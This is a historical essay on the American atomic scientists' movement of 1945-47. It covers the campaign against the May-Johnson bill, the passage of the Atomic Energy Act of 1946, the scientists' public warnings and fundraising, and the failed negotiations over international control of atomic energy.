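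In early January 1946 the Federation of Atomic Scientists became the Federation of American Scientists. The organization's *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945* says the change was meant to attract a wider range of supporters. The new name covered radar physicists and others who had never worked on the bomb. SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists* (2016), an archival catalog entry, describes the 1946 body as a federation of seven associations of scientists and engineers.

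Its aims were broader than those in the site groups' first statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* lists them as international control and peaceful use of atomic energy, the public promotion of science, and the freedom and integrity of scientists and their research. The last was close to what Allison had demanded in September.

### How many people took part

Accounts of the movement often say that it had about 3,000 members and that 90 percent of Manhattan Project scientists supported it. Both figures are in Briggle's encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*. The figures from 1945 are smaller and measure different things.

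| Number | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 | Los Alamos scientists in the front-page report of 14 October 1945 | New York Times |
| About 200 | Met Lab scientists who formed the Chicago association | American Institute of Physics |
| More than 100 | Signers of a petition at Clinton Laboratories | Drueding |
| 515 | Scientists behind the Harvard and MIT appeal | The Harvard Crimson |
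| Nearly 2,500 | Members of the Federation by 1948 | Federation of American Scientists |
| Roughly 3,000 | Everyone in the postwar "scientists' movement" | Briggle |

Briggle uses 3,000 for the whole loose movement, which he calls a minority of American scientists, so it is a mistake to give it as the Federation's membership. The figure also seems too high for the Federation in 1945, since the Federation counted fewer members than that three years later. The four figures from 1945 add up to about 1,200 people, or 700 without Harvard and MIT. That total leaves out Columbia and the Oak Ridge engineers, and it combines people who joined an association with people who only signed something. The movement could plausibly have reached 3,000 by 1946 or 1947, but it was not that large by the end of October 1945.

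Briggle gives no source for the claim that roughly 90 percent of project scientists supported the Federation's mission. The American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists' printed and near-print material records* says that about 90 percent of the Met Lab's scientists, or approximately 200 people, formed the Chicago association, and the broader claim may have started as this one. If the laboratory still had the 250 or so scientists estimated for July, however, 200 members would be 80 percent.

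Thorpe's "almost all" refers to the share of civilian scientists at Los Alamos who signed the September statement, not to a membership rate. The 400 in the October report could have been most of the civilian scientists but only a small part of the whole workforce, which included technicians, support staff and soldiers. The closest figure for participation at Oak Ridge is the number of signers of the Clinton petition, which was more than a hundred. This was more than signed either of the July petitions there asking for restraint, but it does not show what share of the staff joined.

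Participation was therefore very high among scientists at Chicago, and probably at Los Alamos too. Neither result is good evidence about the whole project, particularly Hanford and Berkeley, which are missing from Thorpe's list of site associations.

### Who went first and who held back

Szilard, Simpson, Higinbotham and the chemist Harold Urey are often named as the movement's early leaders, but not all of them were among the first to speak publicly. Szilard came closest, having tried to publish his petition in August and brought the bill to Chicago in October. Simpson contributed mainly by organizing the younger scientists. Higinbotham chaired the first of the site associations and later the Federation, but in September he was asking his members to stay quiet. Allison and Wilson took greater public risks before either association had published anything.

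Urey, a Nobel laureate who had headed the project's laboratory at Columbia, gave the movement prestige that its younger members lacked. In late August he had still been trying to help the government from inside, but Groves balked at giving him the information on supplies of atomic raw materials that he needed for an official report. Urey joined the Chicago association and became one of the movement's most prominent figures.

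Most of the project's other leaders stayed out of the movement. Oppenheimer agreed with many of its goals but believed he could achieve more by keeping the administration's trust. On 2 November, after resigning as director, he spoke to the Los Alamos association as "a fellow worrier about the fix we are in". Compton thought scientists who spoke on politics should make clear that they were speaking as citizens. In early October he complained privately to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by taking their views to congressmen.

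Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, went further and discouraged scientists from joining organizations with non-scientific aims. On 14 December 1945 the physicist Bernard Peters wrote to Oppenheimer that Lawrence made "very drastic and successful efforts" to stop members of his laboratory from expressing opinions. Peters was disappointed that Oppenheimer was not returning to Berkeley and may have exaggerated, but Thorpe's list includes no Berkeley group, which fits his complaint.

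Lawrence was probably not a worried man waiting for others to speak. His draft for the August letter shows that he thought America could keep its lead, and the day after Japan's surrender he wrote to his old teacher that the whole world would realize war was no longer possible. He also wanted Groves to fund his large research program, and in September he asked the general for a written commitment. When he did object, he did so privately. On 11 October he joined Oppenheimer and Fermi in a telegram urging Congress to pass the bill, but the next day he telegraphed Secretary of War Robert Patterson that he did not favor some of its provisions on control and security.

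Some of Lawrence's staff had reason to fear dismissal as well as his disapproval. In October the Radiation Laboratory fired a former union activist on the Army's orders. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother and a physicist there, gave public talks that autumn, but according to FBI documents, Army censors had cleared them in advance. He apparently also followed his brother's wishes and did not criticize the bill in public.

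## The campaign for civilian control of atomic energy

The May-Johnson bill, which Frank Oppenheimer would not criticize in public, was named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado. General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a private lawyer whom the War Department had consulted, wrote it. The Interim Committee was already discussing a draft on 19 July 1945, three days after the first atomic test, although Drueding describes the bill as a hasty product of the weeks after the war.

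Their draft gave four of the commission's nine seats to Army and Navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall replied that atomic energy was mainly a military matter and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Conant also worried about the commission's powers over research, and Bush thought the censorship rules were too broad. The scientists at Chicago made much the same objections in October, but by then Bush and Conant were testifying in favor of the bill.

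### The bill's provisions

The October version neither required nor barred military officers. It created a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy for the daily work. The President would appoint them with the Senate's consent and could remove them at any time in the "national interest". Anderson reported that people at the Met Lab expected an Army man as administrator, a Navy man as deputy, and commissioners too busy with their main jobs to supervise either. They were guessing about the appointments, but with some reason, since Groves had asked in July that the administrator not need the commission's approval for individual decisions.

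The commission would take custody of all ores, plants, stocks, technical information, contracts and patents in the field. It would have full power over research that involved nuclear fission or the transmutation of elements on any scale, although it was supposed to encourage research in universities and hospitals. The Interim Committee had wanted the law to require the commission to set a quantity of material or energy below which university laboratories could work freely. Drueding's description of the October bill suggests that the bill no longer included this safeguard.

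Under the secrecy rules, the commission could suppress any information at its source. Anyone who broke a security regulation, even a chemist who meant no harm by talking too freely at a conference, could be fined up to $100,000 and imprisoned for up to ten years. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives five years instead of ten. The maximum for deliberately passing on information to endanger the country was a $300,000 fine and thirty years in prison.

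The bill also made no allowance for a future international agreement. This omission was at least as alarming as the penalties to scientists who had spent two months arguing that only such an agreement could prevent an arms race.

### One day of testimony, then a second

In a message to Congress on 3 October (Truman Library, 1945), President Truman asked for quick action and warned that many of the project's people were thinking of leaving, largely because they did not know what future policy would be. He asked for a commission, security regulations and "suitable penalties". He also accepted that the essential theory behind the bomb was already widely known, and proposed talks with Britain and Canada on international control. The Los Alamos scientists who had kept quiet until he spoke could find much to like in the message, but the bill itself was less welcome.

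Johnson introduced it in the Senate the same day, but it went no further. According to the Congressional Record (1945), senators introduced twelve other bills that day, all of which went to committees, but Johnson's was "ordered to lie on the table". According to Atomic Archive, Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, held the bill up by a parliamentary maneuver. This order was probably the result of that maneuver.

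The House, which moved faster, held only one day of hearings, on 9 October. May called Secretary of War Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant, who all supported the bill. Urey, Szilard and Edward Condon, a physicist who had quit Los Alamos in 1943, protested that a single day was a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others met a group of congressmen in Washington, and Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California supported them, arguing that "the American people must know more before their representatives act".

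May relented and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 1st session* (1945) covers both days in 141 pages. Szilard and Anderson testified that the bill's strictness would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also presented a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations, whose members argued that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism" because it could classify the evidence of its own mistakes.

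### Why the leaders accepted the bill and their staff did not

Groves, Bush and Conant argued that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush added, by the museum's account, that every country in a "nationalistic world" would seek an equal footing with America, so America had to be strong. Neither argument explains why Bush and Conant had stopped worrying about the points they raised in July. The drafters had dropped the seats reserved for officers, and the two men may have decided that the rest was tolerable, or that an imperfect law was better than none.

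Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill mainly because they wanted a law soon. In their telegram of 11 October they said that delay would hold up work in the field, and that the bill resulted from "well-informed and experienced consideration". Oppenheimer also wanted domestic rules in place as a basis for international negotiation, but he was not enthusiastic about the text. On 17 October he told senators that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and that a wise commission could operate with almost complete freedom. His former staff were worried precisely because they agreed that the bill would allow almost anything.

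According to an unconfirmed rumor, Groves briefed the panel orally and left out the possibility of military control. Drueding thinks this fits the way the panel's support weakened. Arthur Compton, the fourth member, had not signed the telegram. At the second House hearing he objected to the security provisions and regretted that the bill said so little about the benefits of atomic energy. Compton had directed the Metallurgical Project, so young chemists at Chicago who criticized the bill were now publicly agreeing with the project's former director.

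The staff had practical objections to the research powers and the penalties, but they also disliked what the bill implied about American intentions. Howard Curtis of Clinton Laboratories said that a foreign scientist who read it would conclude the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". Szilard complained that nobody could sensibly discuss the machinery while some people thought it was for building power plants and others thought it was for destroying Russia first. Many also feared that secrecy about atomic energy would harm democracy, because voters could not judge the government's policy and officials would always have an excuse to make the largest decisions in private.

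Wartime experience probably made a difference too. Drueding points out that opposition was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where compartmentalization had been stricter than at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos scientists were also more willing to believe Oppenheimer when he said he was working to improve the bill. The two influences are hard to separate because Los Alamos had both the freest discussion and the most persuasive director.

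The delay did harm, as the leaders feared. While Congress argued over atomic energy and a national science foundation, the Army and Navy kept signing research contracts with universities. TIME reported that many scientists thought the military was taking over American science through these contracts.

### How the scientists lobbied

The lobbyists had very little money. The Federation's Washington headquarters was a small office with one secretary, and the movement raised funds by letter and telegram. Scientists came to Washington from the laboratories, called on congressmen and went home. Those who stayed behind wrote letters, telephoned and sent articles to newspapers.

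The Chicago association asked Edward Levi, a law professor at the university, to help with the legal argument. The Nuclear Museum quotes his view that the government could not support a bill that amounted to "a judgement as to how research can be best carried out". On 23 October sixty scientists, educators and civic leaders telegraphed their opposition to the administrator's powers. On 5 November fifty scientists in San Diego wrote to their congressmen that the security rules threatened "independence of American thought and aspiration".

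American scientists were divided over the bill, and some organized in favor of it. Two hundred people, including Oppenheimer, at the California Institute of Technology and other institutions around Los Angeles signed an open letter supporting it. They called themselves "private citizens", much as Compton had advised scientists to do when speaking on politics.

The scientists' best allies were large membership organizations. The museum lists the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and a veterans' group. Supporters also formed the Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. The unions and women's clubs had members in every district, so they could threaten a congressman's reelection in a way that a few thousand scientists could not.

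TIME described the House Military Affairs Committee as "flooded with scientists' protests". In the week of 22 October the committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the secrecy rules. It sent the revised bill to the House with its report, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), and minority views from some members. But the administration began to withdraw its support in early November, and by December the bill had so many opponents in the Senate that nobody brought it up for debate.

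### The McMahon bill in the Senate

On 22 October the Senate created an eleven-member Special Committee on Atomic Energy. Brien McMahon, the Connecticut Democrat who had proposed it, became chairman. Johnson and Vandenberg were members, and Condon served as the committee's adviser.

The committee began open hearings on 27 November, with scientists as the main witnesses. The Federation's members were optimistic about what Drueding calls "physics for senators", believing that a politician who learned the basics of nuclear physics could write a sensible law. The senators spent much of November and December on these lessons. Some people in Washington, however, told the scientists that they were not competent to discuss policy.

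McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. It proposed a commission of full-time, salaried civilians that would be the only producer of bomb material. The commission would have to release scientific information as well as control it, and publish quarterly reports. The penalties were no harsher than those already in the Espionage Act, and any later international agreement would override the law. The scientists wanted a few changes but had no serious complaint.

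According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected to the bill's weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military. He also objected to the rule that commissioners serve full-time, because he thought more eminent people would accept a part-time post. Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal testified that the bill did not provide for proper contact between the commission and the armed forces.

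Harrison Davies, a biochemist, answered Forrestal for the Federation and claimed the support of more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers. That is about twice the total of the site associations' figures for late 1945, so the movement had either grown quickly or begun to count its supporters more loosely. Davies accepted that the commission must talk to the military but argued that military control would break with American tradition.

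President Truman then took the scientists' side. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) asked for a full-time commission "composed exclusively of civilians" and for genuine freedom to do independent research. The letter reached the newspapers on 2 February. On 14 February even Patterson testified for civilian control, though without much enthusiasm.

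Two days later, news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information, some of it about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. Letters to Congress supporting the McMahon bill fell to very few. In a statement, Groves blamed Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for leaking more about the bomb in four weeks than had leaked in the whole war.

On 12 March Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military board. The commission would have to consult the board on everything the board considered relevant to national defense, and the board could acquaint itself with "all matters before the Commission". The scientists saw this as military control under another name, since almost anything in atomic energy could be relevant to defense.

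Thorfin Hogness, a chemist from the University of Chicago, went to Washington a week later and met General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, who favored limits on the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg reworded the amendment to cover only military applications. The committee accepted the new version on 2 April, with McMahon abstaining. Some in the movement thought Hogness could have won more if he had asked, but none of the groups actively opposed the result.

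The committee also rewrote the section on secrecy, changing its heading from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". McMahon's draft had left atomic information open unless the commission restricted it, but the committee's version made it restricted until the commission released it. The Federation's leaders decided to set aside their objections, and the Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June.

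The House was less friendly to the bill. Its Military Affairs Committee added amendments behind closed doors, and Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to delay it by drawing attention to an investigation of alleged subversion at Oak Ridge. On 20 July the House passed its version by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments, one of which put a military representative on the commission.

A conference committee then reconciled the House and Senate texts. The scientists telephoned and telegraphed its members as soon as they learned the names. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, and George Valley of MIT went to Washington on behalf of the Association of Cambridge Scientists. TIME reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, held out for a civilian commission and the House backed down. Both chambers approved the compromise on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

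### What the scientists won and lost

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time | Full-time civilians | Five, full-time, with no other employment |
| Armed forces | Officers could hold the top posts | No formal role | An officer heads the military division, and a liaison committee must be consulted |
| Atomic information | The commission can suppress any of it | Open unless restricted | Restricted unless released |
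| Heaviest penalty | 30 years and $300,000 | As in the Espionage Act | Death |
| International agreements | Not mentioned | Override the law | Override the law |

Civilian control was the clearest gain. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) bars the five commissioners from any other employment, which kept out serving officers, though it does not explicitly require commissioners to be civilians. Only the director of the Division of Military Application had to come from the armed forces. If the liaison committee objected to a commission action, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either could refer the dispute to the President for a final decision.

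The scientists also won better terms for research. The commission had to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", and it could not use research contracts to stop scientists from publishing anything the law allowed them to publish.

But the Act still restricted a great deal of information. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. Information belonged to this category from the moment it existed, whoever held it and however they had obtained it, until the commission decided it was safe to publish. The government could not share information about industrial uses with any other country, including Britain and Canada, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Nobody new could see restricted data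 until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty".

The Act's penalties were milder for carelessness than those in the bill the scientists had defeated, but much harsher for espionage. Its rules on disclosure covered only people who intended to harm the United States or help another nation, or who had reason to expect either result. Someone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it.

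Back at Harvard, Furry called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* reports his complaint that the commission had to share all its information with the liaison committee, while the committee could keep its files closed. He was mistaken, because the Act required the committee to keep the commission "fully informed" of the War and Navy Departments' atomic activities. His other main complaint was accurate, since the President could authorize the armed forces to make atomic weapons themselves.

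### What decided the outcome

The scientists' admirers gave them much of the credit early on. The National WWII Museum quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 1948 that these "political unknowns" had become "a major political factor in the formulation of atomic energy legislation". The museum does not name the scholar, but the source may well be Miller (1948), *A Law Is Passed*. Byron Miller was a government lawyer, and AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* lists drafts of legislation and correspondence about the Act. If the words are his, they come from someone who knew the events closely and had reason to think well of the people involved.

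The scientists cannot have caused the first delay to the May-Johnson bill, which weakens the simplest account, that they stopped it. Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) shows that Vandenberg had already moved in early September to set up a joint committee on the bomb, and that McMahon had introduced his own bill for federal control. Johnson's bill was lying on the Senate's table on 3 October, about six days before Szilard brought copies to Chicago. The delay probably owed more to senators who did not want the War Department and the military committees to settle the matter without them.

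However, Senate politics does not explain the contents of the replacement bill, which the scientists probably influenced. Condon advised the special committee, and scientists were its main witnesses. McMahon's draft met their objections one after another, including their unusual demand that future international agreements override the law. Without the scientists' influence, the committee could easily have produced a milder May-Johnson bill, since Johnson was a member and Vandenberg, as his March amendment shows, did not champion the scientists' program.

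Rivalry within the administration also played a part, though how large a part is unclear. Before Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill, John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave him a critical analysis of it. According to the museum, the War Department had sent the bill to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget or other agencies, which would have given civilian officials their own grievance. According to Atomic Archive, the agencies approved the bill first. Snyder complained that the bill neglected research into peaceful uses, a complaint scientists had been making for weeks. He may have got it from them, or their protests may have been useful to him in a quarrel he would have had anyway.

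Truman's letter to McMahon is the most direct evidence of his reasons. He wrote that since October he had benefited from more technical information and from "expressions of public opinion developed at the hearings". He may have mentioned the hearings partly out of courtesy, since McMahon chaired the committee that held them. He also described civilian membership as an American principle embodied in law since 1870, so the scientists were urging a position he was already partly disposed to accept.

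Public mood seems to have limited what the scientists could achieve. In October 1945 they were inexperienced, had no proper office and faced opposition from the War Department and three famous physicists, yet they forced a second hearing in nine days. By the following March they had a national federation, powerful allies and the President's written support, but they still lost ground on secrecy and on the military's role. They were presumably no less skilled as lobbyists, but the Canadian arrests had frightened the public and the supporting letters had stopped. Hogness needed the Army's Chief of Staff to help him limit the damage.

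## Warning the public, seeking international control, and the decline of 1947

The McMahon Act settled who would run atomic energy inside the United States, but the scientists cared more about international control, which Congress could not enact alone. Drueding describes it as the goal they most wanted and least knew how to pursue. They hoped that if enough Americans understood what the bomb could do, voters would press the government for an agreement with other countries.

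### Books, films and fundraising letters

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited in Chicago, was mainly a place for scientists and officials to argue about policy. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Met Lab physicist, designed its June 1947 cover, which showed a clock at seven minutes to midnight. She later said that she chose the time because it looked good to her eye. The clock became a gauge of danger only in 1949, when Rabinowitch moved the hands to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet test.

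Scientists tried to reach a wider audience through the National Committee on Atomic Information, a Washington office that supplied material to unions, churches, women's clubs and other large organizations. In early 1946, the Federation also published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays. In it, Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan. Einstein argued that only a "supranational organization" could make it impossible for any country to wage war. According to PeaceVoice's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, the book sold more than 100,000 copies, which was a lot for a book of essays by physicists but only about one for every 1,400 Americans.

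To pay for this work, supporters founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May or June 1946, with Einstein as chairman and Urey as his deputy. The other trustees included Szilard, Weisskopf and Hogness. The Committee first asked the public for $200,000, according to doc.surf's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*, and in November it began a campaign for $1,000,000.

The trustees also asked rich and well-connected people to organize local groups of donors, which was slow work. Hanszen (1947), a Houston businessman, took more than six weeks to tell Urey that his duties at the Rice Institute left him no time.

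The Committee did better with a letter that Einstein sent out on 6 August 1947, the second anniversary of Hiroshima. On 29 August its acting director, the MIT physicist Philip Morse, told the other trustees that the letter had brought in about $30,000 in little more than three weeks. He also passed on a plan by Harold Oram, their professional fundraiser, to raise $25,000 a month over the coming year. Oram expected about 40 percent to come through the mail and much of the rest from two small meetings a month in major cities, each with at least one trustee present. Even if the plan succeeded, the Committee would raise $300,000 in a year, less than a third of the sum it had announced the previous November.

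### The appeal to fear

Many of the scientists deliberately frightened people. "I write this to frighten you," Urey told the readers of *Collier's*, a popular magazine, in January 1946. In October 1947 he advised the Emergency Committee against making a film about the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The technical details were secret, and he did not think such a film would have the appeal of the movement's earlier one, which he called "One World or Nothing".

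The Committee built its million-dollar campaign around six "statements of fact", which Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed in full. They were that:

- countries could now make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, and the bombs would become more destructive;
- there was no military defense against them and none to be expected;
- other nations could rediscover the secret processes by themselves;
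- preparing for atomic war was futile and would ruin the social order;
- atomic bombs would "surely destroy our civilization" if war broke out;
- the only solution was international control and, in the end, the abolition of war.

Physicists could speak with authority about whether other nations would rediscover the processes, as Franck's committee had in 1945, but they had no special knowledge of what civil defense would do to American society. The claim about large numbers was closer to a forecast than a fact, since the United States still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The stockpile's size was secret, so some of the trustees may not have known this.

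In July 1947 the trustees met in Princeton to review their first year. TIME's *ATOMIC AGE* (1947) described them as unhappy. Einstein told the meeting that an atomic war might kill two thirds of the people on earth. The reporter pointed out that nobody could check this estimate scientifically, but that it "seemed to be argument enough" for the scientists, who had not examined whether their proposal for world government was politically realistic.

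Some of the movement's friends had doubts too. Licht (1947) sent Einstein a contribution but was "heartsick" to see such men engaged in "the futile effort of trying to make men aware of their danger". Rabinowitch, who had done as much as anyone to spread the warnings, wrote in 1951 that scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational and had frightened many of them into abject fear or blind hatred. Someone terrified of an atomic attack might want the United States to share control of the bomb, but could just as easily want it to build more bombs and trust nobody.

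Einstein seems to have seen this danger by the summer of 1947. His successful fundraising letter, *Letter from Albert Einstein for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* (1947), came with a leaflet called "The Last Hour Before Midnight", but in it he also asked Americans to understand the reasons for the Russians' "profound distrust of everything foreign".

### What the public knew, feared and wanted

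Polls show that most Americans had opinions about the bomb before the movement began its campaign. About two weeks after the bombings, Gallup found that 85 percent approved of using the bomb on Japan and 10 percent disapproved. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports that in October 1945 nearly 70 percent thought atomic weapons should never be used again. Many people must have held both opinions. But few people considered the bomb an urgent problem. When pollsters asked that same month what the country's most important problem would be in the next year, 42 percent said jobs and 2 percent said controlling the atomic bomb.

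A much more thorough study followed in 1946, funded by the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation. The researchers ran national surveys in June and August, before and after the Navy tested atomic bombs on a fleet of ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They combined ordinary polling with longer interviews in which people explained their answers. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues (1947) published the results in a 310-page report, *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*. Eberhart (1947), one of the researchers, summarized the interviews in the June 1947 *Bulletin*, the first issue with the clock on its cover.

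| Subject | Answers in the 1946 interviews |
|---|---|
| The bomb itself | 98% had heard of it |
| The United Nations | A third could not say, even roughly, what it was for |
| How soon other countries could make a bomb | 2% said never, 5% said ten years or "a long time", at least a quarter did not know, and most of the rest expected it fairly soon |
| A defense against the bomb | Well over a third expected America to develop one in time, a quarter said there was none, and a third had no opinion |
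| Their own worry | Half were not at all worried, and a quarter said they were worried |

In a fundraising letter of January 1947, Einstein (1947) summed up the scientists' message as "there is no secret and there is no defense". By the summer of 1946, many more people had accepted the first claim than the second. The public had great faith in American science and reasoned that whoever invented the bomb could invent a defense against it. The movement's publicity may have encouraged this belief by telling stories of what scientists had achieved in three years.

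Even people who accepted the first half of the scientists' argument often did not draw the scientists' conclusion. Those who knew something about the United Nations were overwhelmingly opposed to giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreigners. Many had said a moment earlier that other countries would soon have bombs of their own. They wanted international cooperation in general, but they distrusted Russia and thought their government was already "giving in" too much.

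Only about one in seven of those who were not worried argued that the bomb did not threaten America. The rest mostly said they could do nothing about the danger, that they were busy, or that it was up to the government and the scientists. One person knew the bomb could destroy whole cities but was content to "let the government worry about it". Some found the bomb's power reassuring because they thought no government would dare to start a war in which someone might use it.

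Eberhart concluded that repeating the warnings would not necessarily make people much more concerned. Her evidence supports this, but it does not show that the campaign had failed. Nobody had asked the same questions in the summer of 1945, so the share of people who were worried may have risen to the quarter recorded in 1946. Few people can have encountered the scientists' arguments at length, since fewer than 1 percent got most of their information about the bomb from books and only a small percentage read magazines that discussed public affairs in depth.

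Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, examined more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 and found the same pattern. About twice as many people knew and cared about nuclear weapons as about the negotiations to limit them. He found no evidence that opinions spread from experts and politically active people to the general public, whose attitudes changed mainly in response to events in the news. Government leaders usually mistook the opinions of the politically active, less than a tenth of the population, for those of the whole public. If this was already true in 1946, the scientists could influence Washington without persuading most Americans, but they could easily lose that influence if an opponent checked what the public really thought.

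### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the deadlock

The government took up international control while the scientists were still arguing for it. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month. By then Secretary of State Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them and did much of the thinking.

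The consultants began work on 23 January 1946 and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Secretary of State's Committee on Atomic Energy, 16 March 1946), they recalled that at first they had hoped only to list alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses. After a month they agreed that a plan was possible and on its essentials. They believed that others who studied the facts as closely would also come to agree.

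Franck's committee had suggested that countries could run their own atomic industries while inspectors accounted for the uranium. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If a country could legally own a plant that made bomb material, inspectors would have to work out what the country intended to do with it. The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium mines and run every dangerous activity. Any nationally owned plant that made bomb material would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and discovering one would give other countries an early warning.

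Countries could still run power stations and do research. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants, like Franck's committee, believed nobody could readily use for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing fuel in this way was technically impossible. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement broke down and governments seized what was on their territory, none would gain a decisive lead. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages, and would keep making bombs until the Authority existed.

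The government chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN. Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, did not want to be a messenger for other people's ideas. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and that failure would make every man "the slave of fear" (Williams, 2005). These warnings resembled the scientists' own, but Baruch had changed the plan in several ways.

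| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them, under inspection or license | No control of raw materials |
| American bombs | Transfer in stages after the Authority is set up | Transfer in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
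| Violations | Early warning, and a balance of plants among countries | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | None on atomic matters | Kept |

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation with the Soviet Union to enforce the agreement. Baruch wanted to enforce it through punishment instead, and insisted that no country should be able to veto that punishment. Since the United States could usually count on a majority in the Security Council of 1946, it and its friends could vote to punish the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union would lack the votes to punish them.

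The order of the stages also favored the United States. Soviet officials would have to reveal where their mines and plants were before the Americans gave up anything important. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would also know which Soviet sites to target. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The United States would have had to disarm almost at once, without international ownership of the mines, and Moscow could have vetoed any punishment. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected anybody to accept this. Baruch objected mainly to the veto, although it probably mattered little in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war.

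By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, officials on both sides had given up on an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. Baruch forced a vote at the end of December and won it ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and no plan could work without Soviet consent. The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

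At the Princeton meeting of July 1947, Urey said that atomic scientists generally approved of the American plan and thought the Russian alternative unworkable. He expected no progress at the UN and believed that war would be inevitable once the Russians could make bombs. The trustees now called for a world government strong enough to keep the peace. A committee of chemists, physicists and engineers at Oak Ridge had also come to support world government by the end of 1947, though none of its members had favored it when they began studying it in November 1945. World government was a logical response to the deadlock, but it was far more than the public would accept. Only a year earlier, most of the people interviewed had opposed letting the UN control the bomb.

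### Why the campaign faded

The Federation survived 1947. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, puts its membership at some 3,000 at its height, and the Federation counted nearly 2,500 members by 1948. If both figures are right, it had lost about a sixth of its members. The movement's energy declined much more, partly because it had run out of things to campaign for. It had won most of what it could from Congress in August 1946, and after the UN vote that December, the scientists had no bill to amend and no obvious person to lobby.

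Many of them had also gone back to the work they had left in 1942 or 1943. The delegates who came to Washington in late 1945 were mostly young, with degrees to finish or university posts to find, and the laboratories where they had talked every day were emptying. Oak Ridge had been sending people to Washington to testify in late 1945, but in November 1946 Everet Minett of the Oak Ridge association asked the Emergency Committee for $900 to bring in six prominent speakers over the coming year. He explained that Oak Ridge was so isolated that the association needed them to stimulate thought and action among its own members.

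Full-time organizers were hard to find. In June 1947 Higinbotham, who was still working for the Federation, recommended Minett for a job with the Emergency Committee because he had heard Minett was thinking of leaving science for a while. By October Minett was its acting director. By December the Committee was running short of money. That month Oliver Johnson of the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, a related group, complained to Urey that the lack of funds made efficient work impossible.

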